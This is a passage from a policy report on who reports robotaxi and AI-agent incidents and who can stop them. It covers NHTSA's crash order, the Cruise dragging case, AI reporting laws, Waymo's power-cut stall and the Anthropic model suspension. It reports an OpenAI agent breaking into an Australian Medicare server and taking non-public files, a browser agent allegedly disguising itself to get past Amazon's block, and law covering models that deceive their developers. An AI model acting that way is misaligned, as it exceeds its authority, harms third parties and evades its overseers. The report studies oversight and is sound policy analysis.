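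Earlier versions of the order required every company concerned to report the same crash. Now one report is enough, unless another company has notice of "materially different information". Each company remains responsible for reporting the crash or making sure another company has done so. Nuro could therefore rely on Lucid to report a crash involving one of their robotaxis, but Nuro would be in breach if Lucid never reported it.

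The order lasts until 2028, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. NHTSA answered 14 public comments in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026). Many asked for changes, but the agency kept the order as it was.

### Whether a ride-hailing platform has to report

The order binds only the companies NHTSA has served with it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. The attached list includes Nuro, Lucid, Waymo, Avride, Motional and Zoox, but not Uber or Lyft. Uber therefore has no duty under the order to report a robotaxi crash, even if its support staff are the first to hear of it.

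The regulator could add Uber, but it would have to decide whether Uber qualifies. The order applies to manufacturers and operators, and it defines an operator as the entity operating a vehicle with an ADS on a public road. Uber probably would not be an operator if it only matched riders with another company's cars, but it might be if it owned Lucid robotaxis and managed their daily operation. A separate fleet company would more clearly be an operator, but it too has no duty to report until the regulator serves it with the order.

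One public comment raised commercial ride-hailing. NHTSA replied that it had not based the requirements on particular uses of automated cars, and that doing so would require a larger overhaul of the reporting system. This keeps the order simple but leaves out the company that riders are most likely to contact.

When NHTSA opened an inquiry into robotaxi crashes on 6 May 2026, it addressed the autonomy vendor, Avride, whose own crash reports had prompted the inquiry. Avride's cars have carried Uber riders in Dallas since December 2025, with a supervisor in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document opening the inquiry, lists 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and struck objects partly blocking the lane. Investigators watched video of every crash. The document names Avride as the manufacturer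 and mentions Uber only as the platform on which some of the cars operate.

Avride was the obvious company to ask. Its recall filing of 19 August states that it alone owns, operates and controls the cars and their software (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, 2026). The regulator would have a harder choice with the Lucid robotaxis, since it could ask Lucid, Nuro, Uber or a fleet company.

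The recall filing also shows how long a company can take to recognise a defect. Avride reported the individual crashes as they happened. Between January and March 2026 it released software updates that fixed the dangerous lane changes, and every affected car had them by 27 April. But Avride did not decide that the fault warranted a recall report until 13 August. By then the regulator had sent it detailed questions, and its staff had reviewed the crashes together with records of near misses and times when the automated system disengaged.

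The crash reports let the regulator see a possible pattern and ask about it. Near-miss records might have revealed it sooner, but the order does not require companies to submit them. NHTSA rejected such a requirement in May because it would increase the burden on companies. That is a fair concern for minor events, which could number in the thousands. A narrower rule could cover only near misses in which a human supervisor had to take over to avoid a collision.

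Avride had no outside owners or dealers to notify of the recall, because it owned all 223 cars. Uber had been sending riders to some of them, but it would have had to learn of the defect from Avride directly or the public filing.

### Reporting under the Uber and Lucid agreement

Contracts can require companies to share information that the regulator does not ask them to. Section 6.7 of the 2025 agreement that Lucid published makes Lucid responsible for filing the legally required reports on its cars, including defect reports. If Lucid asks in writing, Uber must supply any information it has that Lucid reasonably needs. Lucid must keep Uber and its fleet operators informed of what it files.

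A duty to answer requests works only if Lucid knows what to request. Lucid could ask Uber for the trip record of a crash it had heard about, but it would not know to ask for a complaint from a rider it had never heard of.

Section 11.1 partly fills this gap by requiring each company to tell the other promptly about any potential "Field Issue". A Field Issue is a product problem that may affect all the cars or a defined group of them, and may involve a safety defect or a breach of safety or emissions standards. If Uber received ten complaints about cars braking for litter, it should tell Lucid. A single complaint about a hard stop might not look like a Field Issue, so the clause is most useful once somebody has seen a pattern.

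Nuro is the company most likely to understand a braking problem, but its duty to report one is unclear. The section mentions Nuro promptly telling both companies about Field Issues, but Lucid redacted the words that introduce this. The redacted words may commit Lucid to putting such a duty in its own contract with Nuro, or only to trying to do so.

Under section 11.2, Uber and Lucid must tell each other about government investigations within a set number of days, which is redacted. If officials ask Uber about the cars it has bought, Uber must refer the inquiry to Lucid to answer. The companies must also cooperate on their answers. If an answer could harm one company's rights, interests or reputation, the company in charge of the answer must consult the other and consider its suggestions in good faith.

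It makes sense for Lucid to reply to officials, because it has a manufacturer's legal duties and a single reply prevents the companies from giving inconsistent accounts of the same brake. But suppose a city official asks Uber why a robotaxi blocked an ambulance. The agreement's definition of the car includes the version with Nuro's software "where the context requires", so Uber might have to pass the question to Lucid. Lucid would then have to ask Nuro why the car stopped and Uber where it was going before replying to the official.

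Consultation could also make an answer more accurate or less frank, depending on what the other company suggests. Regulators can guard against less frank answers by sending the same questions to Uber, Lucid and Nuro at once. The agreement should not prevent this, because it suspends these duties to the extent that an authority forbids them or requests otherwise.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

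On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise developed the software, ran the cars and sold the rides, so nobody else had the car's video. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They played the video in meetings with officials that day but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that the staff had expected officials to see the dragging for themselves in the video, although a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the first part at the meeting, learned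 of the dragging from another agency and did not get the full video until 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports under the Standing General Order. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine.

Cruise recognised that the crash was serious and contacted the authorities within a day, but its report omitted the most important fact, and officials had no independent record to check it against. Requiring more companies to report would have achieved little, because no other company had the footage. A rule requiring Cruise to hand over the complete recording, with a log showing that nobody had cut it, would have been more useful.

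Such a rule would also help with shared services. The vendor usually holds the camera footage and driving logs, so its partners may depend on its account as much as officials depended on Cruise's. If a carmaker only repeats to a regulator what its software supplier has told it, the regulator gets no independent evidence.

### Reporting laws for AI

The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York apply to particular kinds of system or to unusually severe events. No AI law covers every harmful error by an agent the way the Standing General Order covers nearly every robotaxi crash.

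| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer of a frontier model | Developer of a frontier model |
| Recipient | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
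| Faster deadline | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None needed for most cases |
| Start | In practice, December 2027 for stand-alone systems | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Of these laws, only the EU's requires the business using the system, called the deployer, to report incidents. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the provider's duty to report passes to the deployer. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

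An employer that found its recruitment agent had rejected every applicant over 50 would therefore have to tell the agent's supplier. The 15-day limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If authorities count from the employer's awareness, an employer that waited two weeks to contact the supplier could leave it about one day to report. Under the American crash rule, by contrast, the vendor's deadline starts only when the vendor learns of the crash, so late notice can delay the report.

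Even once Article 73 applies, the employer's message may go no further than the agent's supplier. The developer of the underlying model might be the only company able to correct the fault, but Article 26 does not require the employer to inform it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but they can only report those they know about. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that relying on providers to disclose information, as the Act does, is not enough when responsibility is split among so many companies.

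SB 53 puts the duty on the developer of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A business that runs an agent on the model has no duty to tell the developer anything, nor does the cloud host. The law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, if this leads to death or injury
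- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of the model that causes death or injury
- the model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe

New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach closely, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. A developer that sells in both states will probably follow New York's deadline. The 72 hours start only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal investigation can delay the deadline. Neither law would require a report if the furniture shop's agent paid wrong refunds to 10,000 customers.

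### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website holding statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

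The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
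| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of agent evaluation and training runs. People could not have read the records of that many runs as they appeared, so detecting the breach depended on automated checks. Those checks did not alert anyone in time to stop the agent or warn Australia that day.

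OpenAI documented the breach, then took another 29 days to tell the agency. It emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", offered a briefing and evidence, and said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public in late September. He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that he criticised OpenAI's response.

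A better inbox would have shortened the 92-day delay by a day or two. Most of the delay came before OpenAI sent the email, so faster detection and a deadline for telling the victim would have helped much more. The government's own nine-day delay was also too long, because the agency had to pass the news to the national cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute, which might both have needed to warn others.

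OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so no partner could have delayed or lost the report. But a company that holds both roles still has to notice what its agents do and decide to tell people outside the company.

SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report this breach to California. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and the published account does not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. Many of the 80 or more losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit against the company could fall outside the law for the same reasons. A simpler rule would require a developer whose agent has entered an organisation's systems without permission to tell that organisation within a few days of finding out. The Australian government could include such a rule in the AI safety legislation it plans to introduce in 2027.

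### One report or several

Officials could require every company involved in a robotaxi crash to report it, as the American order once did, or accept a report from one. Duplicate reports take time and can make one crash look like three. NHTSA estimates that companies will report about 5,425 crashes involving an automated driving system each year and need two hours for each report. If two more companies reported every crash, the extra reports would take up to 21,700 hours a year. That is more than the 19,208 hours the agency expects the entire reporting programme to take, including reports on driver-assistance systems.

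Reports from a second company help most when it has its own evidence of crashes. Suppose a vendor misses 10% of reportable crashes and a platform misses 30%. If they learn of crashes independently, only 3% will go unreported. If the platform learns of crashes only from the vendor, its reports add nothing and 10% will still go unreported.

To limit duplicate reports, the current American rule requires a second report only if a company has materially different information. But a company cannot be sure its information is different until it knows what the first report contains. The company that files first may claim that parts of its narrative are confidential, and its partner will not find those parts in the public data. Partners could solve this by agreeing to send each other their full reports.

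For minor damage, one report is enough. After an injury, the company with the driving logs should file the full report, and each of the others should send the regulator the evidence that only it holds. For example, the platform might send the rider's complaint, and the fleet company might send its record of the last camera inspection. Limiting these extra submissions to the roughly 2,810 crashes a year that meet the five-day test would cut the extra work to at most 11,240 hours a year. The real figure would be lower, since some robotaxi companies have no partners and a short statement takes less time than a full report. The regulator already encourages companies to cite each other's report numbers, so it could match the documents.

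This would require the regulator to serve the platforms and fleet companies with the order. The regulator should also keep the present rule that every company must make sure somebody has reported. Otherwise, the companies not designated to report would have an excuse not to check.

### Harms that are not crashes

A robotaxi can endanger people without hitting anything, but the Standing General Order did not require a report when, for example, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin without a collision.

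Other people can also harm riders. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) separates "Road Safety", which concerns how the car moves, from "Community Safety", which concerns the people a ride affects, inside the car and on the street. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, accept that robotaxis crash less than human drivers but argue that keeping a car from crashing and keeping its riders safe are different disciplines.

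Suppose two men stand in front of a robotaxi and threaten the passenger. The ADS keeps the car still because driving forward would hit them. The vendor's log records a correct stop for pedestrians, and there is no crash to report. The passenger tells the app company, which may be the only company to learn that anything went wrong.

The United States has no federal requirement to collect data on assaults in ride-hailing cars and taxis, according to GAO's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026). Three ride-hailing companies voluntarily publish some figures. For 2021 and 2022, two of them reported 52 fatal assaults and 4,469 sexual assaults of the five most serious types, in billions of rides. By June 2026, the companies had not published assault counts for 2023 to 2025. Three ride-hailing companies declined to give GAO their unpublished data, and a fourth did not keep a database of assaults.

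These figures come from a business that uses human drivers, so they cannot predict the rate in robotaxis. Removing the driver removes a possible attacker and a possible victim, but also a person who might intervene, call the police or act as a witness. Without a reporting rule, the public will have trouble finding out which effect is larger.

The platform is best placed to report assaults because it knows who booked the ride and receives the complaint. Platforms would need to protect victims' identities and use common definitions, so that one company does not record as "misconduct" what another calls an assault. The operator should add any video from inside the car.

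The regulator also has to check the figures that companies report. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, a newsletter for drivers, says officials processed ride-hailing companies' reports by hand, taking up to nine months for each year's data. The officials never made Uber correct figures that undercounted assaults from 2017 to 2021.

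## Who can stop the system

A warning about a dangerous robotaxi or AI agent prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, sometimes by stopping the service. The company that has the warning may not be able to do that. In the first section's invented cyclist case, the fleet company's staff knew about the uncalibrated cameras, but only the vendor could order the cars off the road. Stopping can also cause harm, because a car that halts in the wrong place can hold up an ambulance.

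### Six kinds of stop

"Stopping the system" can mean holding one car for a minute or withdrawing a company's permission to operate. The table shows who usually has each power. The speeds are approximate because they depend on staffing and preparation.

| Kind of stop | Who holds it | What the holder can see | How fast it can act | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt one vehicle or task | Vendor's remote staff for a car; operator for an agent | Live camera images; the agent's requests | Seconds, or much longer if staff are overloaded | The other cars or tasks |
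| End dispatch | Platform | Bookings, trips and complaints | Minutes | Trips under way and empty cars on the road |
| Ground the fleet | Vendor gives the order; operator collects the cars | Vendor: each car's position and faults. Operator: its depots and field crews | Minutes to order, hours to clear the streets | The same software in other fleets |
| Revert the software | Vendor | Test results and driving logs | Hours to days | The whole service, on an older version |
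| Revoke model access | Model developer or cloud host | Accounts and, on some routes, conversations | Minutes to hours | The agent's other software, its passwords and any half-finished task |
| Suspend a permit | Regulator | Company reports and public complaints | Usually days or weeks | Services elsewhere, and sometimes testing with a driver |

A platform can stop dispatching robotaxis on its own by sending riders human drivers instead. This works well for faulty doors but less well for bad driving, because an empty robotaxi can still hit a pedestrian on its way to park. Delta had the same limited power in 1999, when it ended its code-share with Korean Air but could not ground Korean Air's aircraft.

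Rolling back an update keeps the service running but brings back any faults the update had fixed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. It began the rollback within days of the release and took about 24 hours to complete it.

The operator of an AI agent, such as a furniture shop that uses one to issue refunds, can also cancel the agent's access to the payment system. This stops the agent's refunds immediately, even if the model keeps sending requests for them.

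Taking a robotaxi fleet out of service usually involves at least two companies. Uber suggests in its guidelines that fleet operators prepare to carry out the developer's real-time decisions about the fleet, such as restricting operations after an incident, and plan how to retrieve many cars at once with the staff who handle dispatch, remote assistance and rider support. Uber offers these as examples of what partners have done rather than as requirements.

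It makes sense for the developer to decide whether to stop the cars, because it can see whether the same fault threatens all of them. But the guidelines' entry on incidents covers only decisions that the developer passes to the operator. If a depot manager found water in the sensors of ten cars and the developer wanted to keep them running, the operator would need a contract that allowed it to keep them in the depot.

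The robotaxi that Nuro is preparing with Lucid and Uber has all three companies' names on it, but Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), written for Texas, gives police officers and firefighters one emergency number, which Nuro's staff answer. When the car detects a police car's lights and siren, it stops, then disables its motor, locks its brakes and turns on its hazard lights. A Nuro specialist may be able to move it remotely, but it will not resume driving itself until responders confirm by phone that it may.

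Firefighters can also disable the car by hand. The plan reproduces Lucid's instructions for unplugging or cutting a loop of cable under the bonnet, which isolates the high-voltage battery. If firefighters also cut the cables to both low-voltage batteries, nobody can release the electronic parking brake, so the car becomes harder to move.

### The captain and the dispatcher

At American airlines, the captain and an aircraft dispatcher, who plans flights and follows their progress from the ground, share the power to stop a flight. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes them jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a scheduled flight. The dispatcher must cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely as planned.

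Before an airline flight departs, the pilot in command and the dispatcher must both sign a release. Under the US federal regulation *Responsibility for dispatch release* (eCFR), they may sign only if they both believe that the flight can be made safely. Either can therefore prevent a departure without persuading the other.

Stopping a flight is more complicated after take-off, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Under eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, the captain may not continue towards an airport if the captain or the dispatcher believes that the flight cannot finish safely, unless the captain sees no safer option. In that case, the flight counts as an emergency. The captain has full control of the aircraft throughout.

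A robotaxi service could adopt the same division. The vendor, the operator and the platform could each prevent a car from starting a trip. Once the car was moving, only the vendor would choose where and how it stopped, because only the vendor's software and remote staff can monitor the road. A platform that could switch off a moving car might leave it on a railway crossing.

The airline rule depends on both people feeling free to use their power. The crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 discussed with ground staff whether to divert before the plane crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. According to a Federal Aviation Administration circular, the National Transportation Safety Board later recommended that regulators tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. Robotaxi companies could reduce similar pressure by agreeing that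 a company that stops the service in good faith will not have to pay its partners for lost fares.

### How many companies should have to agree

Giving every company a veto catches more dangers but also causes more needless stops. Suppose three companies each detect 70% of dangers and raise a false alarm on 2% of safe days, and their mistakes are independent.

If any one company may stop the service, a danger gets through only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The service runs on a safe day only if none of the three raises a false alarm, and the probability of that is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%.

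| Rule for stopping | Dangers caught | Safe days lost | How often a safe day is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one company may stop the service | 97.3% | 5.9% | About 21 days a year |
| Two must agree | 78.4% | 0.12% | About one day every two years |
| All three must agree | 34.3% | 0.0008% | About one day every 340 years |

Requiring the vendor, operator and platform to all agree before the system can be stopped is a poor rule. It catches fewer than half as many dangers as requiring two to agree, and saves less than half a day of service a year. One company could also block a necessary stop because that company would lose the most money.

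The choice between the other two rules depends on how severe the dangers are. If 10 days in every 1,000 are dangerous, letting any one company stop the service would catch about 1.9 more dangerous days than requiring two to agree, but it would also stop the service on about 57 more safe days. Losing about 30 safe days of service for each extra dangerous day caught could be worthwhile to prevent deaths, but it is far too much to prevent scraped bumpers.

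The companies could also set different rules for short and long stops. Any one of them could pause new bookings for an hour while the others checked the evidence, but two would have to agree to extend the pause. False alarms would then pause new bookings for about 21 hours a year instead of 21 days. The companies would catch more dangers than under a simple two-company rule only if an hour gave a second company enough time to find a danger it had missed.

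### When every company watches the same data

These figures assume that the three companies make mistakes independently. This is unlikely if all three get their information from the vendor's telemetry, the data that the cars send back about their position, speed and faults.

Suppose the telemetry omits one danger in five, perhaps because the cars do not record people falling nearby. Each company notices 87.5% of the dangers that do appear, so each still catches 70% overall. If any one company may stop the service, together they catch 79.8% of dangers, down from 97.3%. A fourth company watching the same data would barely help, because it would miss the same fifth.

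Shared data can also make false alarms harder to filter out. If a broken sensor reports a danger that does not exist, all three companies may believe it. In the extreme case, where they always raise false alarms on the same days, requiring two to agree to stop the system would lose 2% of safe days instead of 0.12%.

The companies should still share telemetry. A platform with no driving data would probably detect far fewer than 70% of dangers. But each company should also keep its own source of information and assign somebody to check it. The platform has riders' complaints, and the operator has depot inspections. A city's emergency dispatchers are another source, and in San Francisco they had early evidence of trouble.

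### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's robotaxis began to stall. Waymo developed the software, ran the fleet and sold the rides through its own app, so it could stop the service without asking a partner.

Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars wait until somebody answers. This is a sensible precaution for one car, but hundreds of cars needed answers at the same time.

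In a hypothetical case where remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. If that car is first in line at a junction, it also holds up the traffic behind it.

The table combines Waymo's account with the city's, which comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

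| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline; Waymo begins returning cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests to Waymo's remote staff rise far above normal |
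| 5:28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars |

Waymo suspended the service almost an hour after the requests surged and more than three and a half hours after the city saw a car obstruct firefighters. One badly placed car is weak evidence of a fleet-wide failure, but repeated calls from emergency dispatchers are much stronger evidence. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and many were put on hold. One staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, and the mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

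Waymo's cars were still on the streets after it suspended service. The company told them to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might therefore have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their tools treat each car separately.

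Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 such retrievals. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

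The harm is harder to measure. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a stalled car delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks this is an undercount because its staff were too busy to record everything, but admits that it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights.

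Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. It argues that the commission does not need new rules about the event. San Francisco wants the state to require joint exercises with city agencies, emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and data on where and how long cars stall.

The city has the better argument. Waymo's changes should help in the next power cut, but they might do little if an earthquake disrupted the phone network that connects the cars to its staff. A joint exercise could reveal such a weakness before an emergency. Companies that share a fleet would need the practice even more. In Austin, for example, Waymo would have to order the cars back while Uber stopped dispatching them and made room in its depots.

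### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Stopping an AI model can interrupt many more businesses at once than stopping vehicles, though it does not block roads. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and it covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

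Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that American citizens could still use the model in theory, but that he had been unable to.

The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models on Bedrock, had supplied findings that officials considered proof of a national security concern, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. One official described the export controls as a last resort after hours of pleading with the company.

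Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The case shows why a platform that finds a danger may need help to stop it. Amazon could have removed the models from Bedrock, but customers could still have used them through Anthropic's own service and the other clouds. Cutting off all access required action by Anthropic, which only the government could compel.

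The order was broad compared with the problem Anthropic described. Blocking one kind of cybersecurity request might have been enough, and would have let customers keep using the models to write letters or sort invoices. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* reports that when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the article, Anthropic also said that government researchers had found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. If so, the case for shutting down the models completely was weak.

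Customers had no notice of the suspension. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to check the model names in their software, the rules that route requests between models and what happens when a model is unavailable. A business may not know that it depends on Fable 5 if its software is set to use "the best available model".

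If the furniture shop's agent had been using Fable 5 that Friday evening, its requests would have started to fail, some perhaps halfway through a refund. The shop could have switched to an older model that Anthropic still offered, but only after rerunning its 500 test cases. If it had already tested a second model, it could have switched in minutes.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access for its direct customers the next day, after about 19 days without it. Anthropic promised to restore the models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible, so some customers who bought through those companies had to wait longer.

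Critics questioned the government's motives and the legal basis for its order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the order was part of a long dispute over the military's use of Claude. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expressed doubt that the export rules covered the models themselves, since the possibility of a foreigner obtaining controlled information is not the same as releasing it.

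By autumn the government had a new framework for examining advanced models but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The secrecy makes this kind of stop harder on customers, because they cannot judge which models might become unavailable or prepare to lose them.

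### Regulators' powers to suspend

A regulator can stop a service even if every company involved wants to continue, but it usually acts later than the companies could. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took 22 days to suspend Cruise's driverless permits after the dragging crash. The suspension did not cover Cruise's testing with safety drivers, or its driverless cars in other states. Cruise paused those driverless cars two days later.

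Half of the department's 22 days passed before it received the full video, so the rules on sharing evidence affect how useful a regulator's suspension power is.

Since July 2026, California emergency officials have also had a faster, narrower power. They can send robotaxi companies an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and a company must direct its cars to leave or stay out within two minutes. Before this rule, during the San Francisco power cut, the city sent similar messages about a fire near Grant Avenue. Twenty-one minutes after the first one, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo about a car blocking the street. The new deadline should help with cars that can still move, but a car waiting for an overloaded remote worker may be unable to follow the company's direction.

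The effect of a suspension depends on which company holds the permit. If California suspended Nuro's permit, Uber could keep offering other vendors' robotaxis. If regulators could suspend only a fleet company's permit, the same faulty software could keep driving for another fleet company. Once the relevant part takes effect, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act will address this by letting ministers suspend a vehicle's authorisation, whoever operates it. Ministers can also use regulations to create separate powers over operators' licences.

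Somebody also has to decide when a suspended service may restart. The California Public Utilities Commission has asked whether its staff should be able to restore some suspended permits once the Department of Motor Vehicles has restored the permits it issues, if the company shows how it fixed the problem. Waymo supports this and wants staff to handle most driverless permits too, leaving only unusual cases to the commissioners. This would reduce needless delays. But the commission is responsible for passengers, and a car that drives safely may still have a faulty emergency exit, so its staff should check more than whether the department has given its approval.

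Under the EU's AI Act, a business using a high-risk system must suspend use and report the problem if it has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. The supplier must design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it safely. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, these duties do not apply yet.

An employer that found its recruitment agent rejecting every applicant over 50 would therefore have to stop using it, without waiting for the supplier to agree. The employer would also need to find and review the applications the agent had already rejected, because the duty to stop using it does not reopen them. To stop other employers from using the same agent, the supplier would have to disable or withdraw it, or an authority would have to order the supplier to do so.

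The European Commission can also ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. It may first discuss the risk with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. This is closer to the process Anthropic asked for in June, though it would be slower in an emergency.

### Amazon and Perplexity

A website can also stop an agent by refusing it access. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep the agent out of Amazon's shop, and sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access.

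Amazon alleged that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that when Amazon blocked it in August 2025, Perplexity released an update within a day to get around the block. Amazon argued that agents should identify themselves and that Comet put customers' data at risk. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the user and should have the same access as the user, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business.

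In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. The judge found that Amazon was likely to show that the agent had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month, so it did not settle who may exclude an agent.

Amazon has a good reason to want the power to block Perplexity's agent. If the agent started placing thousands of mistaken orders, Amazon would probably notice before any single customer did, and it could block the agent faster than it could persuade Perplexity to fix it. But Amazon also offers its own shopping assistant, so it has a commercial reason to judge a rival's agent dangerous. A block also leaves the agent running on other sites, and a customer halfway through an order may not know whether it went through.

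Under Zhang and Xu's certified delegation, Amazon could exclude an agent for breaking published rules but not for competing with Amazon's own agents. Amazon could keep the right to block any agent immediately in an emergency, provided it told the agent's supplier why and let an outside body review the decision within a few days. Agents would also have to identify themselves, because otherwise Amazon might have to block ordinary customers' browsers as well to stop a faulty agent.

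## Failures that no single company can see

Some dangers are hard for any company to notice, and therefore to stop, because every part works as its maker intended. An *interface failure* is a failure caused by how two companies' parts interact, even though each part meets its own specification.

### A brake update that passes every test

Suppose a vendor designs its driving software for brakes that respond 100 milliseconds after a command. The carmaker then issues an update that makes braking smoother but lengthens the response time to 200 milliseconds. The brakes still pass the carmaker's tests, which allow up to 250 milliseconds. The software also passes the vendor's tests, because the vendor's simulator still uses a response time of 100 milliseconds.

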